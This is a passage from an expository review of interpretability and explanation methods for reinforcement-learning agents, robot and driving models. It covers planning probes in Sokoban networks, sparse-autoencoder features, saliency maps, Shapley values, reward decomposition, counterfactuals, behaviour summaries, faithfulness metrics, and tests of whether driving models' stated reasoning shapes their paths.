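To explain the network's own decisions, researchers have to look at its activations, the numbers its units produce as it runs. Some of the most thorough work of this kind concerns Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them. One bad push can make a level unsolvable, so good play seems to require planning. The network in these studies learned by trial and error, without a built-in model of how the board responds to moves. Its internal state is laid out like the board, with 32 activations for each square in each of three layers.

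Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether the network represents its future moves. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a fact from a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, or "never". Another predicted the direction of the agent's own next move onto the square, or "never". Each probe scores the five possible answers using weighted sums of the 32 activations, so it has only 160 weights and little capacity to solve the puzzle itself. Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 more. As a control, they trained similar probes on the board alone, and these did far worse.

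A probe shows that information is present, but the network may not use it. A probe might read the aisle number from the warehouse vehicle's activations even though the number has no effect on its driving. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers change the activations and watch what the agent does. Bush and colleagues designed 25 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and made 200 by rotating and reflecting them. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. They then added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations on the short route and its weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They ran a similar test on another 200 levels in which one box had a short and a long route to its target.

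With interventions in the third layer, the agent solved 98.8% of the agent-route levels and 80.6% of the box-route levels by the long way round. With random probes and interventions of similar size, it did so in 27.8% and 4.1%. The 27.8% figure has a standard deviation of almost 38 points, so random changes sometimes redirected the agent too. In the first layer, the effect on boxes was much weaker, at 56.2% against 31.5% for random probes. These results are good evidence that the agent acts on the plan that the probes read, at least in small levels built for the purpose.

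Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a tougher test on a similar network with 1.29 million parameters, using hard levels from an existing collection and intervening at many points in the game. Their results show that a probe's success at prediction can differ greatly from its success at causal intervention. The F1 score below measures prediction by combining the share of a probe's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds.

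| What the probe predicts | F1 score (%) | Interventions that changed the action as intended (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move | 86.4 | 49.3 |
| Next box the agent will move | 74.2 | 5.5 |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1 |
| Next target the agent will fill | 54.3 | 4.6 |

The probe for the next box predicts well, but the interventions give little support to the claim that the network picks a box and then acts on that choice. An engineer who saw only the probe's F1 score might make that claim. Intervening with even the best probe changed the action in only about half of cases. The figure rises to 82.5% if success requires only that any one of the three alternative directions works, excluding directions that would obviously get a box stuck.

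In a follow-up on the same network, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected every channel by hand instead of using probes. The network has 96 channels, each holding one activation for every square of the board. In many, a high value on a square means that a box there will move in a particular direction. Changing the box-movement channels redirected the agent in 86.3% of cases, and changing the channels that hold its next action did so in about 99%. Changing the agent-movement channels succeeded in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the earlier probe on the same lenient count. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the improvement to the fact that the probes had also put weight on channels that were correlated with the plan but did not cause the action.

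They also worked out much of how the network builds a plan. Some of its weights start a path next to each box and each target, and others extend the path one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along the path and erase it. When two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but they used this account to get it to solve a 40 × 40 level, by multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4.

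An explanation can predict an agent's behavior correctly and still fail the match premise. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the agent's path channels do not encode length at all. A short route usually wins because its two ends meet sooner, and by exploiting this they made the agent take the longer of two routes. Training penalized the agent 0.1 for every step, but an explanation that it takes short routes because it counts these penalties would be wrong, even though it would usually predict the right route.

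The three papers also disagree about whether the network searches, that is, compares several plans before choosing one. Bush and colleagues watched plans grow from both ends and change when they hit an obstacle, and thought this strongly resembled a search. The 2024 paper reported a failed attempt to find a value attached to each plan and concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in this sense. The 2025 study of the weights showed two routes active at once until one suppressed the other. When the researchers cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. The 2024 failure is a reason to be careful with negative results, because an engineer who probes for a dangerous plan and finds nothing may have looked for the wrong representation.

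Taufeeque and colleagues could label 75 of the 96 channels and found no pattern in the other 21. They tested the division between channels that hold paths and the rest by erasing what each group had stored from earlier steps. Erasing this from the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing it from the remaining 37 cut it by 10.5%. The channels outside the account of planning therefore matter less, but they still contribute. The main mechanisms also appeared in four other networks trained from different random starts, so the account applies to more than one set of weights. They still call it a partial reverse-engineering, and the network is small and plays a game with fixed rules and perfect information.

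### Features inside robot policies

A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. Its activations are harder to read than the Sokoban network's channels. The model represents more quantities than a layer has units, so each unit mixes parts of several quantities. Researchers often separate them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild each activation vector x from a few learned directions:

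$$x \approx b + \sum_i \alpha_i u_i$$

Here b is a constant vector, u_i is one of the directions, called a feature, and α_i is how strongly that feature is on. Training penalizes both the error in rebuilding x and the total of the α values, so most features are off at any moment. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can name, such as "the gripper is holding the bowl".

Researchers can easily invent names for features, so the names need testing. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) fix a list of concepts before they look at any feature. They name a feature after a concept only if the concept is true almost every time the feature is on, and the name must also be accurate on runs not used to choose it. For concepts about what the robot will do next, they also clamp the feature at a high value to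 see whether the robot does it. In the VLA model OpenVLA, this worked for 12 of 14 motion concepts. The share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 0.25 to at least 0.92, while clamping random features by the same amount did not steer the arm.

According to Ahmed and colleagues, a study by Swann and colleagues earlier in 2026 classed at most one feature in ten as general, and fewer than one in 200 in OpenVLA, with most of the others responding only to a narrow set of scenes. Ahmed and colleagues blame the method, which averaged all the positions in a frame (the image patches, words and parts of the coming action) before fitting the autoencoder. They fit every position separately and report many general features. If they are right, the number of meaningful features that researchers find depends as much on their tools as on the network.

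Ahmed and colleagues use the named features to detect failures as they happen. If a gripper closes short of a bowl, an observer can't tell whether the policy got the bowl's position wrong or closed the gripper too early. If the feature for "gripper closing next" is on while "gripper near bowl" is off, their system reports that the policy is about to close the gripper too early. On the VLA model π0.5, this alarm separated failures from successes about as well as one based on the full activations (AUROC of 0.991 versus 0.988, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) and raised half as many false alarms.

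The alarm's score is a weighted sum, so the system can calculate exactly how much each feature contributed. Its report is therefore faithful to the alarm, but it is faithful to the robot's policy only if the features are named correctly and the policy acts through them. The clamping tests support this for some concepts. The system also can't report a cause that isn't on the list.

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) studied five VLA models, mostly in simulation, and found several ways a feature-based account can mislead. They could read the type of instruction from every model's late layers with over 99% accuracy. Yet when they told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 trials. As with the Sokoban probes, the policy did not necessarily make proper use of information that was present in the network.

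An autoencoder can also reconstruct almost all of the activations and still lose information the robot needs. When Grant and colleagues averaged π0.5's 50 action positions and replaced its activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the reconstruction captured over 95% of the variation, but the success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. Single features were no more reliable as explanations. Depending on the model, removing one had no effect in 28% to 92% of concept-task combinations, perhaps because several features carry the same concept. In many layers of π0.5 and another model, GR00T, removing one often made the policy fail completely. Such a failure doesn't confirm that the feature meant "grasp", because the robot can no longer do anything.

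In their main experiment, they recorded whole sets of activations while π0.5 did one task, then inserted them in place of its own when it was given a different scene and instruction. By their measure, the robot followed the recorded task's path 99.6% of the time. On a real robot arm, they moved the object 10 to 15 cm after recording, and in all 50 trials the arm went to the object's old position. They conclude that the model runs a movement tied to fixed coordinates, and that this explains why small changes in a scene make it fail.

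That conclusion may be too strong. Grant and colleagues inserted the activations into layers 16 and 17 of the 18-layer module that generates the movements, where any policy about to move an arm would probably hold coordinates. Without the insertion, the arm went to the object's new position, so the complete policy did respond to where the object was. The results also vary between models. The same measure gave 57.0% for GR00T, but 6.7% when they compared the arm's velocity instead.

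Work on driving models has run into a different problem, deciding what to look for. In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) edited single objects out of road images and followed the effect through the layers of the driving model Alpamayo 1. They report that the module that produces the vehicle's path amplifies the differences it receives. But across three runs with different random seeds, under 6% of objects kept the same rank in importance, and only about 40% of those in the top three stayed there. They blanked every camera except the front one and gave the model a single still image, so its internal responses may differ in ordinary driving.

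The largest model that Grant and colleagues studied has 7 billion parameters, over 5,000 times as many as the Sokoban network. They extracted 79 concepts from more than 520 autoencoders across the five models. Ahmed and colleagues work from a layer near the middle of each model. Neither group traces how the weights turn these features into a movement, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues traced how the weights produce a path across a Sokoban board. An engineer can learn that the feature for closing the gripper activated too early, but not yet why.

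## Explaining single decisions and overall behaviour after training

Most post-hoc methods explain a policy without tracing its network's internal calculations. Some change the policy's inputs and record how its output responds, others split its expected reward into parts, and others pick moments from recorded runs for a person to watch. These methods therefore work on policies far too large to analyse internally, but their results may not match what produced the action.

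### Which inputs mattered

An attribution method gives each input a number for how much it contributed to a decision. If the input is an image, people usually look at these numbers as a saliency map, a heat map laid over the picture. Many methods start from the gradient, which Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, write as:

$$E(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

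Here x is the image and S is the score of the output to be explained, such as "stop". The gradient measures how fast S would change if a pixel changed slightly. The gradient can mislead when the score has levelled off. If a trolley fills the image and the stop score is already at its maximum, slightly changing any pixel barely changes the score, so the gradient is near zero everywhere. A variant called integrated gradients avoids this by adding up gradients along a path from a blank baseline image to the real one.

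Other methods alter part of the image and run the network again. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) describes versions for game-playing agents that blur a small region, cover it with a grey mask or paint over a whole object in the background colour. Atrey, Clary and Jensen point out that the game would never produce such images, so the network may not respond sensibly to them. A drop in the score might then come more from the strange patch than from the missing object.

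Panda and colleagues try to avoid this problem by having an image generator fill the gap with plausible road. They made 3,062 edited images from 210 driving scenes and measured how far each removal moved the driving model's predicted path. Removing a red traffic light moved it by 0.76 m on average, and removing a green one moved it by 0.23 m. Other results are harder to interpret. In one scene the most influential object was a tennis racket, and for 49% of objects, removal brought the model's best path closer to the one the car actually took.

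They suggest that redundant cues are partly responsible. If a pedestrian and two red lights all indicate that the car should stop, removing any one of them may change little, and a method that removes one object at a time will give all three a low score.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, share out credit in such cases. The method scores every combination of inputs, adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order, and averages how much the score rises when a given input joins. Suppose the warehouse vehicle has a camera and receives a message that the crossing is occupied. Its stop score is 0 with no input, 0.6 with the camera alone, 0.2 with the message alone and 1.0 with both. The camera adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.8 if it comes second, while the message adds 0.2 or 0.4:

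$$\phi_{\text{camera}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.6 + 0.8) = 0.7 \qquad \phi_{\text{message}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.2 + 0.4) = 0.3$$

The values add up to the full score of 1.0. If any one of three cues were enough on its own to stop the car, each would get a third of the credit.

The two numbers don't show that the camera and the message together score 0.2 more than the sum of their separate scores. The Shapley method splits this extra 0.2 equally between them. Suppose the vehicle stops whenever the score is above 0.65, and the gateway then loses the message. A supervisor who mistakes 0.7 for the camera's separate score expects the vehicle to stop. The camera's separate score is 0.6, so the vehicle continues.

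The analyst also has to decide whether "no camera" means a black image, an average image or an image from another run, and the choice can change the answer. A vehicle that learned to stop in darkness might give a black image a stop score close to 1, so the camera would get hardly any credit. The number of combinations is a more practical difficulty, since 20 inputs have over a million. SHAP, the best-known tool of this kind, therefore approximates the Shapley values, which introduces some error.

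### Which rewards decided the choice

Attribution is little help when the reason for an action lies in the future, as with the queue at the end of the short aisle. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, split the reward into types with names that people understand. Each type has its own Q value, and these add up to the total. For the vehicle at the crossing, the values might be:

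| | Progress | Collision risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | +4 | −6 | −2 |
| Stop | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Stop minus continue | −4 | +5 | +1 |

Stopping scores 1 higher overall because its advantage of 5 on safety outweighs its disadvantage of 4 on progress. The bottom row is what *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls a reward difference explanation. This type of explanation suits contrastive questions because it compares the action with a specific alternative.

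With a dozen reward types, the row would be too long for a supervisor to take in. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore propose a minimal (in their wording, minimum) sufficient explanation. This is the smallest set of advantages whose total exceeds the total of all the disadvantages:

$$\text{smallest } M \subseteq P \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{c \in M} \Delta_c > \sum_{c \in N} |\Delta_c|$$

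Δ_c is the difference between the two actions on reward type c, P is the set of types on which the chosen action does better, and N is the set on which it does worse. In the example, M contains only collision risk, because 5 is greater than 4. If stopping also gained 0.5 by saving battery, the explanation would not change. But if the disadvantage on progress were 5.2 instead of 4, collision risk would no longer be enough, and M would have to include battery too.

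The short version can hide how close a decision was. If stopping lost 4.9 on progress instead of 4, it would win by only 0.1, but the explanation would still be "collision risk". An engineer setting the rewards would want to see the whole row.

Reward decomposition is only partly a post-hoc method, because designers ideally choose the reward types before training. An agent trained this way learns a separate Q value for each type and picks the action with the highest sum. The explanation is therefore faithful to how the agent compares actions, although it doesn't explain why the network estimated the collision risk at −6. A faithful explanation can still be wrong about the world. If the network misses the grey trolley, the table will show a small collision risk for continuing, and the agent will act on that estimate.

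Engineers can also estimate the separate values for a trained policy by observing which rewards follow its actions. These estimates describe an action's consequences, which may not be what caused the policy to choose it, as with the step penalties in Sokoban.

### What would have changed the action

To find a counterfactual explanation, a program searches for the smallest change to the situation that would have led to a different action:

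$$\text{minimize } d(s, s') \quad \text{such that} \quad \pi(s') \neq \pi(s) \text{ and } s' \text{ is physically possible}$$

The search runs the policy on altered states s′ and keeps the closest one in which the action changes, where d measures how far apart two states are. For example, if a vehicle running the small decision tree from earlier stopped at a distance reading of 2.8 m with the crossing reported clear, the search finds that it would have continued at 3.0 m.

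*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) counts counterfactuals among the "inherently faithful" methods, because the search accepts a change only after running the policy itself. That is fair if the claim is only that the policy acts differently in s′, which the result proves. The result does not show how the policy reached either decision.

The condition that s′ must be physically possible excludes many changes that a search could otherwise return. For a policy that uses camera images, the smallest change is often faint noise spread over many pixels, which no camera would record and no person would notice. A security engineer might want to know about it, but it doesn't help a supervisor understand how the vehicle responds to trolleys. Inputs also have to agree with each other. If the search moves the trolley in the distance reading but not in the camera image, the result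 is a combination that the sensors could never produce. The search should move the trolley and then work out what every sensor would read, which is easy in a simulator and hard with recorded images. An explanation such as "It would have stopped in time at 1 m/s" is useful only if the vehicle could have slowed to 1 m/s after the trolley came into view.

Even among possible changes, which one is smallest depends on how d is defined. Moving an obstacle by 0.2 m and delivering a message 0.1 seconds sooner might each change the action, and there is no natural way to compare metres with seconds. Redundant causes are also a problem. Suppose the gate closes when there is an object in the crossing and the latest message is too old. Removing the object or supplying a newer message would not open the gate on its own, so an investigator who changes one input at a time could conclude that neither mattered.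 A proper search would have to change both together.

### What an action makes possible later

Sometimes it is useful to explain an action by what it leads to. Suppose the long aisle in the earlier example ends at a lift to the upper floor, where the vehicle receives its reward of 10 for delivering a pallet. "It took the long aisle to reach the lift, which it needs for the upper floor" explains why the vehicle took a route with an immediate penalty of 1. Reward decomposition would show only that the long aisle scores better on deliveries.

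To build such a causal-chain explanation, a designer draws a diagram of which variables affect which others, and a program estimates the strength of each link from recorded runs. The program then follows the links from the action to the reward and reports the links in between. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a wider family of methods that build an approximate model of the agent and generate explanations from it. The explanations are therefore true of the approximate model. Errors also build up along the chain. If each of three links is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the whole chain is right only about 73% of the time.

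A chain can also describe the building correctly but misrepresent how the policy chose the action. The lift leads to the upper floor whether or not anything in the network represents the lift. Engineers could test this in a simulator by closing the lift, sending the vehicle a message that it is closed, and checking whether the vehicle still turns into the long aisle. If it does, the chain describes an effect of the turn but explains its cause poorly.

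### Summaries of behaviour

None of these methods gives a person much idea of how an agent behaves over a whole shift. A behaviour summary tries to do so with a few short clips. HIGHLIGHTS, which Amir and Amir introduced in 2018, picks the clips by how much the choice of action matters in each state:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

The program runs the agent, calculates I(s) for every state the agent visits, and keeps the states with the largest gaps, along with a few steps before and after each. If the agent always takes the action with the highest Q, this gap equals the weight VIPER uses to choose training examples for its decision trees.

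The gap, like that weight, depends on the agent's own estimates, so those estimates determine what a summary leaves out. The next table uses the rewards from the earlier crossing example.

| Situation | Estimated Q(continue) | Estimated Q(stop) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trolley plainly blocks the crossing | −100 | 0 | 100 |
| The crossing is 99.5% likely to be clear | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A grey trolley blocks the crossing, but the network estimates that the floor is empty | 1 | 0 | 1 |
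| It is too late to brake | −100 | −100 | 0 |

A summary with room for five clips would probably show the vehicle stopping for five plainly visible trolleys, which would make it look very safe. It would leave out the grey trolley, because the agent's mistake about the floor also makes the gap small, and the moment when a collision became unavoidable, because no action was better than another. It would also leave out routine inefficiency. If the vehicle stops needlessly at 300 nearly clear crossings in a shift and loses 0.5 each time, it loses 150 in total, more than it would lose in one collision, but no single stop looks important.

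Engineers can reduce the problem by adding clips of runs that ended badly and a random sample of ordinary driving, because neither selection depends on the agent's estimates.

### Early tests of saliency maps

Researchers have tested the match premise most thoroughly for saliency maps. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed two checks, which they ran on image classifiers, not agents. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and observed whether the map changed. A map that stays the same can't be explaining what the network learned. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorized over 95% of the shuffled labels, although it could only guess on new images. A useful map should change in this test too.

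Plain gradients and a method called GradCAM passed. Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps barely changed even when the whole network was random. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple, untrained program that outlines shapes. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After the researchers had randomized several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still visible, but the signs of the values (whether a pixel counted for or against the label) were unrelated to the original ones. Someone who judged the maps by eye could easily have missed the change in signs.

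*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this, reporting that the results of the weight test depend on the task. Guided BackProp and plain gradients both passed when the images contained two objects and only one determined the label. So the 2018 failures may be weaker evidence against Guided BackProp in general than they seemed. Passing is also weak evidence that a map is correct, because a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong things. Nobody knows what the correct map would be, as the 2021 paper acknowledges.

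Atrey and colleagues asked the same question about agents that play Atari games. They first reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour. In 40 of them, researchers proposed an explanation of what the agent was doing. Only three claims, or 7%, came with further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues then tested some explanations of this kind by changing the game itself, so that the pictures stayed realistic. In Breakout, where a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, agents are often said to learn to aim at a tunnel through the wall. The saliency map is bright around the tunnel, but the brightness faded when they shifted the bricks to the left and grew when they shifted them to the right, rather than simply moving with the tunnel. In Amidar, a maze game, saliency had almost no relation to how close enemies were,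 although the map had suggested that the agent reacted to nearby enemies.

These results are stronger evidence against the stories than against the maps. A map could correctly show that pixels near one tunnel affect the agent's choice, even if the agent does not generally aim at tunnels. Another Amidar experiment raises more doubt about the maps themselves. The displayed score was highly salient, so the researchers froze it, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent earned less reward, which fits the map because it suggests the agent did use the score. However, the size of the drop varied a lot between the four changes, while the saliency hardly varied. An engineer could have learned from the map that the score mattered, but not which changes to it would be harmful.

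Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are "an exploratory tool rather than an explanatory tool". They used one type of agent and two games, so the specific failures may not carry over to a robot. The lack of experiments in the literature is the more general worry.

### Scoring faithfulness

More recent evaluations try to quantify faithfulness. According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers commonly remove the features or states that an explanation marks as critical and treat a larger drop in the agent's performance as higher fidelity. They may also remove the features marked as unimportant, which should have little effect. Both tests share the perturbation methods' problem with unrealistic inputs.

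There is also no single correct way to rate an explanation. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that any two of three measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. One measure, sufficiency, is how far the model's score falls when it receives only the inputs that the explanation selects, so a small fall is good. Another, comprehensiveness, is how far the model's score falls when those inputs are removed, so a large fall is good.

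A vehicle with two cameras that show the same scene illustrates the conflict. Suppose its stop score is 0.8 with either camera or both, 0.2 with the message alone, and 1.0 with the message and at least one camera. One explanation selects the front camera and another selects the message:

| Explanation | Fall with only the selected input | Fall without the selected input |
|---|---|---|
| Front camera | 0.2 | 0 |
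| Message | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The front camera scores higher on sufficiency, and the message scores higher on comprehensiveness. Both measures are valid. An engineer designing a fallback for network failures needs to know whether the camera alone is enough, while an investigator may want to know whether the vehicle would have acted differently without the message.

The third measure, infidelity, compares the changes that an attribution predicts with the changes that actually occur. In the earlier example with one camera, the Shapley values predict that the score will fall by 0.7 without the camera and by 0.3 without the message, but the actual falls are 0.8 and 0.4. Attributions of 0.8 and 0.4 are therefore perfect if the test removes one input at a time. If the test removes both together, they predict a fall of 1.2 when the score can fall by only 1.0, and the Shapley values are perfect instead.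 Because the result depends on the test, a buyer learns very little from a manufacturer's report of "95% faithful" that doesn't name the test used. Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness leaves such choices open, so evaluators should justify them by what the explanation is for.

Kim and colleagues use a more direct test in CRAFTER-XAI-Bench, a benchmark of 41 questions about agents in Crafter, an open-world survival game. They trained three agents with different rewards, one to seek diamonds, one to hoard items and one to avoid attacking monsters. For each explanation, a language model writes five predictions of what the agent would do if some detail of the situation changed. The researchers make each change, run the agent, and count the correct predictions.

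In most of the methods the paper compares, a language model writes the explanation, in some cases after using SHAP, HIGHLIGHTS, counterfactuals and direct edits to the game state. The paper's own method also splits the draft into separate claims and tests them on the agent. For example, if one claim is that the agent made a stone pickaxe because it prioritised gathering iron, the method can remove the iron from the scene and check whether the agent still makes the pickaxe.

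| How the explanation was produced | Faithfulness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Tool outputs shown directly, without state edits | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| Language model with tools in a set workflow | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus a general review of the draft | 0.18 | 0.84 |
| The same, plus tests of its claims on the agent | 0.46 | 0.90 |

Without the tests, giving the language model SHAP and the other tools made almost no difference to faithfulness, even though its explanations were fluent and detailed. Asking it to reconsider its draft didn't help either. Only running the agent improved faithfulness, and this used about 38,700 tokens per question, compared with 14,900 for the same workflow without tests.

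The gain may be somewhat overstated. The method checks its claims by editing the game state, and the benchmark scores them in the same way, so an explanation can score well by repeating the results of the method's own tests. Kim and colleagues also note that they didn't give the other methods an equal number of extra runs. A score of 0.46 means that over half of the predictions were still wrong. Some of those errors may have come from the language model that turned the explanations into predictions, so the score doesn't measure the share of true statements in an explanation.

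The paper makes a good case for testing on unusual agents. On three familiar data sets about diabetes, credit and reoffending, the language model without tools scored 0.74, slightly above the 0.70 of the paper's own method; guessing would score 0.5. The model could use general knowledge of the subject to predict what a classifier would do. A test on a vehicle that drives sensibly would have the same flaw, since almost anyone can predict that it will stop for a person.

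All of these scores rely on the policy's behaviour, because nobody knows the true mechanism inside a large network. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) recreate a system whose every step is known, the Atari 2600 console, in a form that lets researchers calculate gradients through it. Their version exactly reproduces the memory and screen of a reference emulator on 64 games. Researchers could use an attribution method to identify which byte of a game's program set the colour of a pixel, then check the answer. Maier and colleagues have shown that this is feasible but have not yet scored the standard methods. Success would also be limited evidence about agents, because the known mechanism is the console's and not that of a network playing on it. The console's logic has no gradients, so they are calculated from a smoothed approximation, and a wrong attribution might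 be caused by the smoothing rather than the method.

### Attribution as a source of hypotheses

The best defence of attribution is that, even if most of this criticism is right, a saliency map can be useful for suggesting what to test without being a finished explanation. Atrey and colleagues themselves offer a template for such tests. A researcher states which objects are salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about them and what behaviour should follow, then changes the game to see whether it does.

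In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) added up the saliency of all the pixels in each object, averaged it over 50 images and tracked it during training. In Breakout, agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN ended up with about 60% of their saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20% for agents trained with A2C and PPO. QR-DQN, A2C and PPO had similar final scores, so performance alone would not have revealed this difference.

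The maps suggested that the DQN and QR-DQN agents would be vulnerable to changes in the bricks. When Beylier and colleagues recoloured the bricks, the performance of these agents collapsed almost completely, while A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Recolouring the score display and the wall, which had little saliency, had no measurable effect on any of the agents, which makes it less likely that the DQN and QR-DQN agents were failing at any unfamiliar picture. Three other saliency methods also showed the heavy reliance on bricks.

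An object's share of the saliency doesn't measure its share of the risk. A2C and PPO agents had a fifth of their saliency on the bricks but performed no worse when the bricks changed colour. The researchers also had to choose the objects in advance, so the totals could not have shown whether the agents relied on something no one had listed, such as a shadow.

Another experiment by Beylier and colleagues gives less direct support for its hypothesis. Simulated arms learned to press coloured buttons in fixed positions, and the saliency maps showed more reliance on the sense of joint position than on vision. The researchers suspected that the agents had in effect memorized where the buttons were. Agents trained with moving buttons did show more saliency on the buttons, as expected, but they also performed far worse. A more direct test would be to train an agent with fixed buttons and then move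 them.

The warehouse engineers could do the same. If a saliency map is bright on a yellow floor marking whenever the vehicle stops, they can cover the marking and send the vehicle through again, with and without a trolley in the crossing. The result will show whether the vehicle depends on the marking, even if the map was only roughly right. This test requires running the policy, so a customer who receives only the saliency map can form the same suspicion but can't test it.

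## Reasons that autonomous systems state in words

Some autonomous systems output a reason in plain language before they act. A driving model might produce the sentence "Slow down for the red traffic light ahead since it is red", and then a path on which the car slows down. A supervisor can read this reasoning without special tools. Because the sentence comes before the path, the supervisor may also assume that it caused the path. If it did, the match premise would hold automatically.

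### From image to sentence to path

Most of the evidence comes from vision-language-action (VLA) models for driving, especially NVIDIA's Alpamayo family. According to *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the model first converts camera images and the car's recent motion into tokens, the units a language model processes in sequence. It then generates, one token at a time, a short piece of reasoning that links a driving decision to its causes. Finally, a network called the action decoder refines random noise into 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature values, which set the car's path for just over six seconds.

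Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, describe the process with two probabilities:

$$c \sim p(c \mid x), \qquad a \sim p(a \mid c, x)$$

Here x stands for the camera images, recent motion and any written instructions, c is the reasoning and a is the path. The inputs x appear in both steps because the decoder can still use the images after the model has generated the reasoning. In Alpamayo, according to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), every layer of the decoder draws on stored values for the images, motion, prompt and reasoning together. If the decoder learns to ignore the values for the reasoning, the second step becomes p(a | x). The model still generates the reasoning first, and it may match the path perfectly. In the warehouse, an image of a trolley could separately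 cause the sentence "Stop for the trolley" and the braking.

Ordinary training does little to prevent a planner from ignoring its stated decision. Zhang, Shum and Breckon (2026) point out in *Commit2Drive* that in recordings of expert driving, the scene determines the decision, so a planner can reproduce the expert's path from the scene alone. The recordings never show the same scene with a different decision and path, and the planner would need such examples to learn that the decision matters.

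Designs also differ in how much of the reasoning can reach the path at all:

| Model | What links the reasoning to the path |
|---|---|
| AutoVLA | The model generates action tokens directly after the text |
| Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 | The decoder uses stored values for the text and the images |
| ORION | The planner receives a single planning token, not the text |
| MindDrive | A decision token picks one of seven candidate paths |
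| OmniDrive | Nothing, according to Manalu and colleagues |

MindDrive links its decision tokens to candidate paths, but choosing a different token hardly changed the driving. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, the seven paths amounted to the same speed decision in 86% of frames, and two of them ended only about half a metre apart on average.

*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 130 methods, warns that text can look like reasoning even when a separate planner produced the action. It also describes methods that use written reasoning in training but shorten or omit it when the car drives. The reasoning may improve such a model without giving a supervisor anything to read.

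In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) call reasoning functional if it improves the driving and faithful if it reflects the process that selects the action. NVIDIA's main results for Alpamayo-R1 show functional benefits. For example, it planned up to 12% more accurately on difficult cases than a version that outputs only a path.

Foutter and colleagues compared two versions of Alpamayo on 200 samples to see whether its stated reasoning and its path improve together. One version had learned only from demonstrations, and the other had received further training by reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether their reasoning differed and whether it fitted the scene. The further training often improved the path even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. The researchers call the link between reasoning and path inconclusive,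 which seems right, because this kind of comparison can't show what either version used to choose its path.

### Editing the reason

A more direct test is to change the reasoning and keep everything else the same. Manalu and colleagues did this with four models, using 799 scenes from a data set called DriveLM and 349 driving events from another, PhysicalAI-AV. They made five kinds of edit:

- Delete: remove the text.
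- Filler: replace it with meaningless tokens of the same length.
- Swap: insert the decision from another scene.
- Mistake: have a language model rewrite the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right".
- Negate: reverse the decision with a fixed template, for example from stopping for a pedestrian to proceeding because the path is clear.

A model may react to any change of wording, even one that leaves the meaning alone. The researchers therefore also tested a paraphrase of each text and subtracted its effect:

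$$\Delta_T(s) = D\big(a_T(s),\, a_{\text{self}}(s)\big) - D\big(a_{\text{para}}(s),\, a_{\text{self}}(s)\big)$$

For scene s, a_self is the path the model produces with its own text, a_T is the path after edit T, and a_para is the path after the paraphrase. D is the average distance between matching points on two paths. To judge whether the result is large, it was compared with how far the path moves when the cameras are blanked.

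In an invented example, negating the text moves the path by 0.4 m, paraphrasing the text moves it by 0.3 m, and blanking the cameras moves it by 5 m. The change in meaning accounts for the 0.1 m difference between negating and paraphrasing, or 2% of the blanking effect. Without the paraphrase for comparison, the figure would have been 8%, mostly because of the change in wording.

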